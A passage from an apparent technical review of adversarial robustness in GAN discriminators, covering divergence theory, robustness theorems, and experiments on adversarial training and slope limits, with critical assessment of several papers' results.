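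Fawzi and colleagues extend the inequality to any classifier f for which the distance from x to the boundary is at most a constant times |f(x)|. Piecewise linear functions, including ReLU networks, have such a constant. But for a trained network the constant is generally unknown and may be large, so the inequality does not yield a useful number.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the bound with square images that contain one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, but changing every pixel by a fools it. On 2×2 images with a = 0.05, this change has Euclidean length 0.1. A quadratic classifier that responds to the line's direction also separates the classes perfectly, but fooling it takes a change of length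 0.71, whatever the value of a. They conclude that classifiers are fragile when they are too inflexible for the task.

That conclusion depends on what the labels mean. A classifier that uses brightness has learned the wrong thing if the labels refer to the direction of the line, but if the task is to determine whether the two sets come from the same distribution, the difference in brightness is as real as the difference in direction. If both sets contained only vertical lines, brightness would be the only difference, and no discriminator, however flexible, could be both accurate and robust. A more flexible discriminator can gain robustness only if the distributions also differ in some larger way that a simpler one misses.

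### Perfect discriminators

The normal distributions above overlap, so even an ideal discriminator makes some errors. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) argue in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that the distributions of real and generated images usually do not overlap. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64×64 colour image can reach only a thin surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 12,288-dimensional space. Real photographs also seem to occupy a thin set, although the evidence for this is partly empirical.

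If the sets of real and generated images are closed, bounded and disjoint, there is a gap g between them. A discriminator can output 1 within g/3 of every real image and 0 within g/3 of every generated one, with a smooth transition in between. Such a discriminator makes no errors, and its gradient is zero at every sample.

The sets may also cross. Two curves in a plane typically meet at isolated points, and if each distribution is spread continuously along its curve, those points have zero probability. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator still exists, unless the sets coincide or touch in a special way that almost any small random shift would destroy. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then ln 2, its maximum, however close the two sets are, so it is the same for a generator whose images look excellent as for one that produces noise.

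To check this, they trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its error fell towards zero in every case, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates. *Wasserstein GAN* reports a similar result during normal training on 64×64 photographs of bedrooms, where the discriminator's estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence often stayed close to ln 2 while the generated images visibly improved. Neither experiment proves that the supports are disjoint, but both are consistent with the theory that the exact divergence is a poor measure of visual quality.

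The zero gradient in these theorems gives no protection beyond the flat regions. In the disjoint case, the output has to fall from 1 to 0 over a distance of g/3 at the narrowest point, so the average slope there is 3/g. The gradient at the sample gives an attack no direction to follow, but a perturbation only slightly longer than g/3 can reach the steep part. The theorems also prove only that a perfect discriminator with flat regions exists. The training objective depends on the discriminator's outputs at the samples, so many functions with very different outputs elsewhere can achieve the same value.

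When a GAN's discriminator is nearly perfect, minimising ln(1 − D) gives the generator almost no gradient. Arjovsky and Bottou found that the gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator updates. Many developers minimise −ln D instead, but its gradient involves dividing by D, which magnifies small discriminator errors when D is near 0. The measured gradients of this loss grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved.

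Adding random noise to both real and generated images makes their distributions overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou warn against training the discriminator on noisy images but updating the generator with gradients computed at its clean images. The clean images have zero probability under the noisy distribution, so errors on them do not add to the discriminator's loss. They expect such a discriminator to be extremely susceptible to adversarial examples, which the generator could find without producing better images. They propose adding noise during the generator's updates too.

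### Two points a small distance apart

The simplest distributions without overlap are two point masses, as in Simon-Gabriel's example of two nearby inputs. Let P always produce 0 and Q always produce t. The table gives their dissimilarity for several values of t. The fifth column uses a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1, and the last uses whichever width makes MMD largest.

| t | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein-1 | MMD, width 0.1 | MMD, best width |
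|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 1.414 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 1.414 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.1 | 0.887 | 1.414 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

For two point masses at 0 and t, total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence take their maximum values whenever t is nonzero, while Wasserstein-1 distance equals |t|. MMD with a Gaussian kernel of fixed width σ equals √(2 − 2e^(−t²/2σ²)), which grows roughly as |t|/σ at first and then levels off near √2.

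*Wasserstein GAN* obtains the same values of total variation, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein-1 for points spread evenly along two parallel line segments a distance t apart. *Deconstructing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) uses two one-dimensional normal distributions at an angle to each other. Jensen-Shannon is zero when the angle is zero and saturates at every other angle, whereas Wasserstein-2, which penalises squared distances, changes continuously. The paper adds that a dissimilarity can also be too weak, in which case it is continuous but its gradient may vanish. The table's fifth column shows something similar at the other end of the scale, where MMD has almost stopped rising by t = 1.

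Adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to both point masses produces the two normal distributions from the start of this section, with s = σ and m = t. For t = 0.001 and σ = 0.01, total variation falls from 1 to 0.04. With noise, total variation rises gradually as t moves away from 0 instead of jumping to 1, and how fast it rises depends on σ. Because of this dependence on the noise, Arjovsky and Bottou do not regard the noisy divergence as an intrinsic measure of the original distributions.

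The smooth behaviour of the Gaussian MMD extends beyond point masses. *Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies* (Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues, 2020) considers bounded kernels whose functions fade to zero far away, and identifies which of them make MMD follow weak convergence on unbounded spaces. The kernel must be continuous, and its MMD must separate all finite signed measures (differences between weighted distributions), not just probability distributions. Gaussian kernels meet both conditions. The paper also corrects an earlier theorem by Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf, with counterexamples among kernels outside this class.

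### A wrong function or an unstable dissimilarity

An attack can exploit a fixed discriminator's mistakes without changing the true dissimilarity. In the earlier example of normal distributions with m = 0.02 and s = 0.01, an attacker could lower every sample from Q by 0.04. This would move the centre of Q from 0.02 to −0.02, leaving Q as far from P as before. But the old discriminator assigns everything below 0.01 to P, so it would label 99.9% of the perturbed samples from Q as P. It would even score them as more typical of P than P's own samples. A new discriminator trained on the perturbed samples would again be right 84% of the time.

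Retraining corrects that mistake but cannot stabilise an unstable dissimilarity. If P and Q are both point masses at 0 and an attacker moves Q to 0.001, an unrestricted retrained discriminator will give the maximum difference, which is the correct total variation. By contrast, if the attacker moves each sample by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, exact Wasserstein-1 changes by at most ε, by the triangle inequality, and MMD with a Gaussian kernel of fixed width σ changes by at most ε/σ.

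The table's last column shows how retraining can remove this stability. In *On gradient regularizers for MMD GANs*, Arbel, Bińkowski and colleagues (2018) study MMD with a kernel trained to separate the distributions as well as possible. For point masses, training can make the kernel's width small relative to any nonzero t. Each fixed kernel gives a dissimilarity that is smooth in t, but the maximum over kernels jumps from 0 at t = 0 to √2 at every other t.

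Arbel and colleagues prove that requiring all the critics training could choose to share one bound and one Lipschitz constant restores continuity. A finite slope for each critic is not enough, since each narrow kernel in the example has one too. With a deep network inside a Gaussian kernel, a common limit on the network's Lipschitz constant is sufficient.

### When a robust discriminator makes the GAN objective robust

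Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, reach a related conclusion for GAN objectives in general. They write the objective for a generator G and discriminator D as

L(G, D) = E_P[ f(−D(x)) ] + E_z[ f(D(G(z))) ],

where z is the random input to the generator and D is an unrestricted score. The choice f(v) = −ln(1 + e^v) gives the original GAN, with D as the score before the sigmoid, and f(v) = −v gives the Wasserstein GAN. Let ℓ(G) be the largest value of L(G, D) over all allowed discriminators. This is the value for a discriminator retrained to its optimum.

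Now let an attacker add a perturbation u(z), of size less than ε, to each generated image. Suppose that no such perturbation changes f(D(G(z))) by η or more on average over z. Theorem 4.1 states that the retrained objective then also changes by less than η:

|ℓ(G) − ℓ(G + u)| < η.

The proof compares the retrained discriminator with the old one. Let D_G be the best discriminator for G. Once the images have moved, the best discriminator does at least as well as D_G does, so

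ℓ(G) − ℓ(G + u) ≤ L(G, D_G) − L(G + u, D_G).

The terms for real images on the right-hand side cancel, leaving the average change in f(D_G) on generated images, which is less than η by assumption. So the perturbation cannot lower the objective by η or more. Exchanging G and G + u gives the bound on an increase.

The exchange needs an assumption that the theorem doesn't state clearly. The second half of the proof uses the best discriminator for the perturbed images, so that discriminator must also be robust. Suppose that P and Q are both point masses at 0. A discriminator that always outputs zero is then optimal and perfectly robust, and the original GAN objective is −2 ln 2. If Q moves to 0.001, an unrestricted discriminator can bring the objective arbitrarily close to 0, a rise of almost 1.39, even though the old discriminator was robust. The theorem holds in both directions if every allowed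 discriminator meets the robustness condition.

In the more familiar attack, someone tries to lower the objective so that generated images pass as real. If the old discriminator is optimal and withstands the perturbation on average, retraining cannot help this attacker, because it cannot lower the objective below the old discriminator's value on the perturbed images. An attacker who wants to make matching distributions look different may still benefit from retraining.

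Theorem 4.2 replaces the condition on f(D) with one on the score. If f is concave and the score changes by less than η on average, the objective changes by less than Cη. Zhou and Krähenbühl define C as the average, over generated images, of the steeper of f's slopes at the scores before and after the perturbation. Since f is concave, its change between two scores is at most the steeper slope times the difference between them, and the bound on the objective then follows from Theorem 4.1.

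That step has a gap, because the average of a product can be larger than the product of the averages. The stated bound can fail if the score moves most on the few images where f is steepest. The step is valid if C bounds the slope at every image. The slope is always below 1 for the original GAN and exactly 1 for the Wasserstein GAN, so both results hold with C = 1. The least-squares GAN uses f(v) = −½(1 + v)², whose slope is unbounded, so it needs a further assumption.

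The exact Jensen-Shannon divergence is a maximum over all functions, and it can be discontinuous where Wasserstein-1 is continuous, as *Wasserstein GAN* claims. A GAN objective restricted to discriminators with a common slope limit does not have these jumps. Zhou and Krähenbühl say that their results contradict the claim in *Wasserstein GAN*, and they note that its counterexample uses a discriminator with infinitely large weights. The two claims are compatible because they concern different sets of discriminators.

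The size of the limit still matters. With point masses at 0 and t, let the discriminator be D(x) = ψx with |ψ| at most K. For small t, the original GAN objective rises from −2 ln 2 by about K|t|/2. At t = 0.01, a change of less than three brightness steps, the rise is 0.005 if K = 1. If K = 1,000, it is 0.693, which is practically the most that this kind of discriminator can achieve. The objective is continuous in both cases. Zhou and Krähenbühl's corollary that continuous discriminators give a continuous objective therefore needs the same qualification as the result for kernels. Without a common limit on ψ, the maximum over all D(x) = ψx is discontinuous, even though each of these discriminators is continuous.

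Their condition is still weaker than a Lipschitz limit, which bounds the discriminator's slope everywhere. It covers only generated images and nearby points, and only on average, so the discriminator may be steep elsewhere. This lets them design penalties that are easier to impose during training.

### Scores without a scale, moving targets and averages

Researchers usually measure an attack on an image classifier by how many predicted labels it changes. A critic outputs a score with no natural unit instead of a label, so the useful measure is how far the attack shifts the average score, relative to the gap between the average scores of real and generated images.

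An exact Wasserstein-1 critic has a slope of at most 1, and the gap between its average scores on real and generated images equals the Wasserstein-1 distance. An attacker therefore has to move the generated images by at least that distance on average to close the gap. Moving them by the same average distance according to an optimal transport plan would turn the generated distribution into the real one, so the exact critic is as robust as its task allows. A trained critic with the same slope limit may have a smaller gap, which less movement may be enough to close.

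A discriminator's correct output also changes during training. If real images are nine times as dense as generated ones around a particular photograph, the ideal output there is 0.9. Once the two densities are equal, it is 0.5, though the photograph is just as real as before. A perturbation that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5 would therefore cause an error early in training, but later 0.5 would be the correct score for the unperturbed photograph. *Wasserstein GAN* reports that training sometimes became unstable when the critic used an optimiser with momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward, and tentatively attributes this to the critic's changing loss.

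The robustness in Zhou and Krähenbühl's theorems is, like a dissimilarity, an average over a set. If the average change in score has to stay below 0.01, the score of one image in a thousand can still change by almost 10. That may be acceptable for comparing two distributions, but it is a weak guarantee for a detector that judges photographs one at a time.

An attacker can also distribute a budget unevenly across samples. Pydi and Jog prove that an attacker who may move each sample by at most ε can do no more damage than one limited only to an average move of ε. With an average limit of 0.01, for example, the attacker could move only 1% of the samples, each by a distance of 1. This would change a classifier's accuracy by at most one percentage point. But if a critic's score rises at a constant rate in the direction of the move, the attack would change the average score as much as moving every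 sample by 0.01.

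## Experiments: attacking GAN discriminators and training them on the attacks

The theory leaves open how steep a trained discriminator is and whether a flatter one improves the generated images. In 2019 and 2020, several groups attacked the discriminators of small image GANs and trained new discriminators on the attacks. Most wanted better images, so they measured image quality much more carefully than robustness.

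### How little it takes to fool a discriminator

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, trained a GAN with residual networks and attacked its discriminator with a single fast gradient sign step of 1/255. The attack reduced the share of real photographs that the discriminator classified as real from 98% to 50%. The network used pixel values from −1 to 1, so if the 1/255 is measured on that scale, the attack changed each value by half a brightness level.

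With a budget of one full step, the score of the random neuron from the theory section shifts by 0.22 at 32×32 and by 0.43 at 64×64, which changes the answer only when the score is already near the boundary. The trained discriminator therefore either had steeper gradients than a random network or gave many real photographs scores close to the boundary. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only real photographs.

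In *Direct Adversarial Training for GANs*, Li, Xia and Li (2020) attacked the discriminator of a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, trained on handwritten digits and stopped before its generator had converged. They perturbed generated digits until the discriminator scored them like real ones, and real digits until it scored them like generated ones. In the first version of the paper, an attack succeeds when the perturbed image's score comes within 0.02 of the score of an image from the other set. Generated digits needed 3.2 gradient steps on average and real digits 3.88, which gives the paper's figure of about 3.5.

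Matching a score to within 0.02 is harder than crossing the boundary, so 3.5 steps suggests a weak discriminator. But the criterion doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, and it is easier to meet if the two scores start close together. The step count measures how quickly the attack works. It doesn't show how small a change is enough, and it can't be compared with an accuracy at a fixed budget.

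After adversarial training, the same attack needed 37.36 steps for generated digits, twelve times as many as before, and 7.44 for real ones, only twice as many. A later version of the paper describes this change as a reduction, but its numbers are the same.

### A target that moves with the scores

To make a generated image pass as real, an attacker needs the discriminator to give it a score typical of real images. That score drifts towards 0.5 as the generator improves, so the attacker's target changes during training, whereas an attacker who wants a classifier to label a cat as a truck has a fixed target. An attack that still aimed for an early value such as 0.9 would give generated images higher scores than almost all real ones. A fixed target would not suit a Wasserstein critic either.

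Li and colleagues therefore recompute the target at every update. Let g₁ be the function that the GAN objective applies to the scores of real images, such as the logarithm in the original GAN. For a real image x, the perturbation is

δ = −ε ∇ₓ | g₁(D(x)) − average of g₁(D) over the current generated images |.

The discriminator then trains on x + δ with the label "real". Generated images are perturbed correspondingly, towards the current average for real ones. Here ε multiplies the gradient itself rather than its signs, so the perturbation is larger where the discriminator is steeper, and ε does not cap the change to a pixel.

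As long as the real image scores above the average generated one, a linear approximation gives

g₁(D(x + δ)) ≈ g₁(D(x)) − ε ‖∇ₓ g₁(D(x))‖².

Training on the perturbed image thus amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. If the real image scores below the average generated one, the penalty changes sign and training rewards a steeper gradient. Li and colleagues regard this as useful, because a discriminator that ranks the images wrongly needs to change quickly. With a single step, the moving target affects only the sign of the penalty. Over several steps, it would also determine where the attack stops.

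In their CIFAR-10 experiments with the Wasserstein loss, a plain penalty on the squared gradient gave an FID of 43.06, worse than the 29.43 with no regulariser, while direct adversarial training gave 25.67. The plain penalty and adversarial training agree to first order on correctly ranked images, so the gap between them must come from wrongly ranked images, curvature, or the strength of the penalty.

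The choice of images to perturb made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, a GAN with spectral normalisation (which limits the discriminator's slope layer by layer) had an FID of 19.75. Perturbing only real images during the discriminator's updates gave 19.48, perturbing only generated images gave 19.64, and perturbing both gave 17.93. Perturbing images during the generator's updates as well raised FID to 292, and training failed. Arjovsky and Bottou had recommended adding random noise at that stage, but this evidently doesn't carry over to adversarial perturbations, which interfere with the gradient the generator follows.

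Adversarial training can also make a discriminator too good for its generator. In the first version's experiments with a Wasserstein GAN and a gradient penalty, adversarial training produced worse images when the discriminator was updated five times for each generator update.

### Attacking the real photographs

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary GAN training already contains half of adversarial training. Suppose that the generator's weights take one gradient step with learning rate η, and let J be the matrix of slopes of an image's pixels with respect to those weights. The image then changes by about

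−η J Jᵀ ∇V,

where ∇V is the gradient of the GAN objective with respect to the pixels, the same gradient that an attacker would follow. The discriminator trains on images from the updated generator, so it regularly meets images that have moved in a direction chosen to fool it. It never meets perturbed real photographs. The supply of real photographs is also finite, while the generator can produce new images without end.

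Adversarial symmetric GANs also attack the real photographs. After each ordinary discriminator update, the method uses the fast gradient sign method to perturb the current batch of real photographs so that they look less real to the discriminator. It then updates the discriminator again with the perturbed photographs still labelled "real". The perturbation reuses the gradient already computed in the first update. The paper reports that training takes about 25% longer, but its timings (26.40 seconds per pass through the data instead of 19.83) imply 33%.

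The perturbation budget has to be small. Liu and colleagues tried several on CIFAR-10, with three runs each, and 1/255 worked best. Budgets from 0.5/255 to 3/255 improved on the ordinary GAN, 0.2/255 made little difference, and larger budgets gave worse images than no defence. They attribute the harm to visibly degraded photographs still being labelled as real, which teaches the discriminator to accept them, so that its gradient misdirects the generator. They also advise against perturbing images at the start of training, when the discriminator is still weak.

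Two controls test whether the perturbation's direction matters. With a perturbation budget of zero, the method updates the discriminator twice on the same photographs, and the results resembled those of the ordinary GAN. With Gaussian noise in place of the gradient, FID was slightly worse than for the ordinary GAN. So neither the extra updates nor random noise at this level explains the improvement.

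The gains from adversarial training varied widely. With a DCGAN, FID fell from 28.05 to 25.50 on CIFAR-10, from 20.45 to 10.90 on CelebA (photographs of celebrity faces), and from 25.36 to 18.08 on photographs of bedrooms. With a residual network, FID on bedrooms improved from 175.70 to 45.96, but a score of 175.70 means that ordinary training had failed. The best results, 5.88 on faces and 8.00 on bedrooms, came from adding spectral normalisation to adversarial training. The paper gives no result for spectral normalisation alone on those two datasets, so it is unknown how much adversarial training contributed to the best scores.

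Perturbing generated images as well as real ones lowered FID on CIFAR-100 only slightly, from 26.54 to 26.24, compared with 28.60 for the ordinary GAN. This fits the claim that the generator already supplies such attacks. Li and colleagues' ablation doesn't fit it, because perturbing real images alone achieved almost nothing and the gain required perturbing both kinds. Zhou and Krähenbühl perturbed only generated images and reported larger gains on CIFAR-10 than Liu and colleagues did. The architectures and perturbations differ across the three studies, but together they give no good reason to think that discriminators are especially vulnerable to perturbations of real photographs.

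### Penalising the change in score

Zhou and Krähenbühl keep the ordinary training images and add a penalty for sensitivity around generated ones. In the notation of their robustness theorems, their adversarial regularisation is

ρ(D, G) = E_z[ max over ‖v‖ < ε of ( D(G(z)) − D(G(z) + v) )² ],

and the discriminator maximizes L(G, D) − λρ(D, G), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their main experiments, a single step along the normalised gradient stands in for the maximum over v.

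Theorem 4.3 connects λ to the robustness condition of Theorem 4.2. If the loss function f is never positive, the best regularised discriminator satisfies

E_z | D(G(z)) − D(G(z) + u(z)) | ≤ √(−2f(0)/λ)

for every perturbation u of size less than ε. The proof compares the best discriminator with one that always outputs zero. The constant discriminator has an objective of 2f(0) and no penalty, so the best one must satisfy L − λρ ≥ 2f(0). L cannot exceed zero because f is never positive, and therefore ρ ≤ −2f(0)/λ. The bound follows because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

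For the original GAN, f(0) = −ln 2, and the bound is √(1.386/λ). With λ = 1 this is 1.18, enough to raise a sigmoid output from 0.5 to 0.76. Guaranteeing an average shift below 0.01 would require a λ of about 14,000. Zhou and Krähenbühl also use the regulariser with the Wasserstein loss, which the theorem doesn't cover because that loss can be positive. The bound also isn't guaranteed for a trained network, since training finds neither the best discriminator nor the worst perturbation.

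Zhou and Krähenbühl found this penalty often too weak in practice. Their alternative, robust feature matching, applies to the features φ in the network's last hidden layer, from which the score follows as D(x) = w · φ(x):

ρ_r(D, G) = E_z[ max over ‖v‖ < ε of ‖φ(G(z)) − φ(G(z) + v)‖² ] + α‖w‖².

The term α‖w‖² prevents the network from evading the regulariser by shrinking its features and enlarging w to compensate. The same comparison with a zero discriminator gives a bound of −f(0)/(λ√α). With their α = 0.0001, this is 69/λ for the original GAN, which is far looser than the other bound at λ = 1. The regulariser they call much stronger in practice therefore has the weaker guarantee, so the guarantees are a poor guide to which works better.

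Their main comparison uses three GAN losses and two datasets, and the table gives the FID for each combination. "Random noise" means noise added to the images, and the gradient penalty pushes the length of the discriminator's gradient towards 1.

| Data and loss | No regulariser | Random noise | Gradient penalty | Adversarial regularisation | Robust feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 34.25 | 32.28 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
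| CIFAR-10, least squares | 32.03 | 32.89 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein | 41.58 | 49.80 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |
| CelebA, original | 34.63 | 14.23 | 19.61 | 12.04 | 12.15 |
| CelebA, least squares | 36.27 | 14.06 | 21.56 | 15.60 | 11.45 |
| CelebA, Wasserstein | 53.50 | 19.41 | 16.12 | 14.16 | 13.40 |

Robust feature matching beat the gradient penalty and random noise in every row. Adversarial regularisation did worse than the gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 under the Wasserstein loss (28.42 against 26.20) and worse than random noise on CelebA under the least-squares loss (15.60 against 14.06). The CelebA results also suggest that adversarial perturbations don't account for the whole gain, since under the original loss random noise alone achieved 90% of the improvement from adversarial regularisation, compared with only 19% on CIFAR-10.

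Zhou and Krähenbühl also drew 55 set-ups at random, varying the loss, architecture, batch size and learning rate. They trained each set-up four ways: with no regulariser, with random noise, with a gradient penalty and with robust feature matching. Robust feature matching gave the lowest (best) FID in 37 set-ups and the highest in 3. The gradient penalty gave the lowest in 11.

Li and colleagues later ran the same methods on CIFAR-10 with Zhou and Krähenbühl's published code but different optimiser settings, and the ranking changed. The gradient penalty now beat both of Zhou and Krähenbühl's regularisers under all three losses. The margin was narrow under the original loss (27.80 against 27.89 for robust feature matching) and larger under least squares (24.40 against 26.05) and Wasserstein (26.03 against 26.83). Under least squares, both regularisers did worse than no regulariser. Li and colleagues'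 own method, direct adversarial training, beat the gradient penalty by 0.82, 0.02 and 0.36 points under the three losses respectively.

The new settings alone lowered the unregularised Wasserstein result from 41.58 to 29.43, a bigger change than most of the differences between regularisers. Neither comparison reports how much FID varies between training runs. An advantage of a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence for any of these methods, and even the larger gains may depend on the baseline's settings.

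### Robust labels and robust generators

*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2019) combines a GAN with PGD training. Its discriminator has one output that separates real images from generated ones and another that names the object's category. PGD perturbs each real image before the discriminator trains on it. After GAN training, Liu and Hsieh fine-tune the category output on perturbed real and generated images, so the generator supplies additional training data.

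Under a PGD attack of about five brightness steps, the fine-tuned network classified 57.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 53.7% for a network with ordinary adversarial training. At about ten brightness steps, the figures were 30.3% and 23.6%. Without an attack, the two were nearly equal, at 81.1% and 81.5%. On 143 categories of ImageNet photographs at 64×64 pixels, the Rob-GAN network was more accurate both without an attack (32.4% against 20.1%) and under an attack of about 2.5 brightness steps (19.1% against 12.5%).

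These accuracy figures are evidence that the category output is robust to an iterative attack, but they were measured after fine-tuning on classification alone and don't cover the real-or-fake output, which is the one relevant here. A network that resists being made to confuse cats with trucks may still mistake a slightly altered generated image for a real one.

Liu and Hsieh measured image quality with the Inception Score, which is based on a pretrained classifier's outputs; higher is better. On the ImageNet categories, their generator exceeded a spectrally normalised GAN's score of 11.5 at 64×64 within 25 passes through the data, and that GAN's score of 28.2 at 128×128 within 50. They also changed the training loss, but they tested that change and adversarial training separately, and adversarial training sped up learning under the new loss.

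Liu and Hsieh's explanation of the speed is less convincing. To raise its images' scores from near 0 to near 1, the generator must change its weights by at least about 1/(L_D L_G), where L_D and L_G are the Lipschitz constants of the discriminator and the generator. They infer that a steep discriminator makes the generator move slowly. But the inequality only shows that a small move can be enough to fool a steep discriminator. The length of a gradient step grows with the discriminator's slope, so the generator might also move too far. Li and colleagues make much the same argument, with the same gap.

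Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Network*, perturb real images, generated images and the generator's random input during training. The image perturbations make real and generated images harder for the discriminator to separate, and the input perturbations make the generator produce its least convincing images. Applying this method to a residual Wasserstein GAN lowered FID from 22.19 to 19.79 on CIFAR-10 and from 42.60 to 39.62 on STL-10, another set of object photographs.

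In Zhang and colleagues' ablation on CIFAR-10, the Inception Score was 7.76 for the ordinary GAN, 7.75 with random noise of the same size as the perturbations, 7.86 with robust training of the generator only, 8.01 with robust training of the discriminator only, and 8.25 with both. The image perturbations had a Euclidean length of 4, which typically changes each value in a 32×32 colour image by at least nine brightness steps. Adversarial symmetric GANs deteriorated at much smaller budgets. Such large changes may have done no harm here because perturbed images had only a tenth of the weight in the loss. Whatever the reason, the best budget of 1/255 is not a general rule.

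Zhang and colleagues tested robustness by feeding trained generators the worst nearby random inputs and recomputing the Inception Score. Ordinary GANs lost quality, while the robust GAN hardly changed. This test measures the generator's robustness and doesn't show how an image perturbation would change the discriminator's score.

### Whether the generator finds adversarial examples

Li and colleagues attribute unstable GAN training to generators that unintentionally attack the discriminator by producing adversarial examples, which are images that raise the discriminator's score without looking more real.

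Some observations support them. The formula with J Jᵀ shows that the generator follows the discriminator's gradient. Liu and colleagues plotted that gradient for photographs of faces. It looked like noise in an ordinary discriminator but showed the outlines of faces after adversarial training. A generator that follows a noisy gradient can raise its score without producing better faces. Li and colleagues also saw sudden jumps in the estimated Wasserstein distance of an ordinary Wasserstein GAN, and the jumps largely disappeared with adversarial training.

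However, the generator can change its images only through its shared weights. The matrix J Jᵀ therefore mixes the entries of the pixel gradient and may suppress the fine patterns that an attack relies on. The jumps in the estimated distance could have come from the optimiser, since *Wasserstein GAN* had already reported instability with momentum.

Smoothing alone also explains most of the results. All of these methods reduce the discriminator's gradient, and a discriminator with smaller gradients might train a generator better even if generators never find adversarial examples. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding adversarial training to a Wasserstein GAN that already had a gradient penalty lowered FID only slightly, from 37.22 to 36.62, as one would expect if the two methods have the same effect.

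The failure of Gaussian noise to help in the control is only weak evidence against smoothing, because random noise at 1/255 hardly moves a score, as the single-neuron arithmetic showed. Zhou and Krähenbühl tuned the settings for each method, including random noise, and on faces their noise gave most of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues' larger noise did not help on CIFAR-10, so the direction of the perturbation probably matters on some datasets.

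Searching more thoroughly for adversarial examples during training helped only slightly. With adversarial symmetric GANs on CIFAR-10, FID was 25.50 with a single-step attack, 24.99 with four PGD steps and 25.12 with twelve, although twelve steps tripled the training time. Zhou and Krähenbühl obtained 24.06 with their single normalised step under the original loss and 26.00 with PGD. Under the Wasserstein loss, adversarial regularisation with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower optimisation method, gave 40.57, barely better than no regulariser. If generators were exploiting adversarial examples, the more thorough searches should have helped more, so these results suggest that the better images come from moderate smoothing rather than resistance to strong attacks.

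Li and colleagues also report that direct adversarial training lowers the percentage of generated CIFAR-10 images with adversarial examples. A flatter discriminator would lower that percentage whatever the generator did, so this result also fits both explanations. A better test would be to score the generator's images before and after an update with a second discriminator, trained separately on the same data. If the generator had found a quirk of its own discriminator, the second discriminator's scores should rise much less than the first's. This test would miss weaknesses that the two discriminators share, and Fawzi and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect some.

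### Better images are not evidence of robustness

A lower FID shows at most that the generator's images have become closer to real ones, and FID is an imperfect measure of that closeness. FID does not measure how far an attacker can move the discriminator's score. The table lists how each method's developers tested the trained discriminator.

| Method | Perturbed in training | Attack on the trained discriminator | Result |
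|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation and robust feature matching | generated images | none reported | |
| Adversarial symmetric GAN | real images | one step of 1/255, real images only | accuracy of 93%, against 50% without the defence |
| Rob-GAN | real images | PGD on the category output, about five brightness steps | accuracy of 57%, against 54% for ordinary adversarial training |
| Direct adversarial training | real and generated images | gradient steps until the score matches the other set | 37.4 steps for generated digits and 7.4 for real ones, against 3.2 and 3.9 |
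| Robust GAN | real images, generated images and the generator's input | none reported | |

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, show that such results can fail under closer examination. They examined nine defences for image classifiers from ICLR 2018, whose developers all claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: they made the gradient useless for an attack but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits on the attack that the developers had chosen.

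They adapted the attack to each kind of defence. When a defence included a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans the image, they ran the defence as designed and replaced that step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. When a defence changed the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. When a defence repeated a computation so often that the gradient vanished or exploded, they rewrote the problem in different variables. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031, four defences that relied on obfuscated gradients retained accuracies between 0% and 9%.

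A sigmoid output can unintentionally make a discriminator's gradient useless for attacks. At the flat ends of the sigmoid, an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient of the probability stalls, but the same attack on the score before the sigmoid would proceed normally. If the test attack used gradient-proportional steps, as the training does, this could inflate the step counts for direct adversarial training.

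Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a failed evaluation, including a single-step attack that succeeds more often than an iterative one, a success rate that does not rise when larger perturbations are allowed, and inputs that survive an attack with no limit on the perturbation. The last sign is easy to check on a discriminator, because an attacker with no limit can replace a generated image with a real photograph that the discriminator accepts. A gradient attack that still fails when allowed changes that large is not working, however robust the network is.

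Adversarial training held up well in their study. A classifier trained on PGD attacks kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and they found no sign that it relied on obfuscated gradients. But most of the GAN methods train on a single gradient step, and networks can learn to produce misleading gradients that defeat one-step attacks. Liu and colleagues tested their discriminator with the same kind of single step they used in training. Its 93% accuracy is therefore an upper limit on its robustness at that budget, and its accuracy under PGD might well be much lower.

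## Experiments: limiting how steeply a discriminator's score can change

A limit on the discriminator's slope, unlike training on particular attacks, would bound the effect of every attack, because a perturbation can change the score by at most the slope limit times the perturbation's length. GAN developers have tried many ways of imposing such a limit, mostly to stabilise training. Some of these methods guarantee a limit, while others only penalise steep slopes at the points checked during training.

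### What a limit buys

Suppose that a critic f has Lipschitz constant 1 in Euclidean distance. If an attacker may change each of the d input values by at most ε, the perturbation δ has a length of at most ε√d, so

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ε√d.

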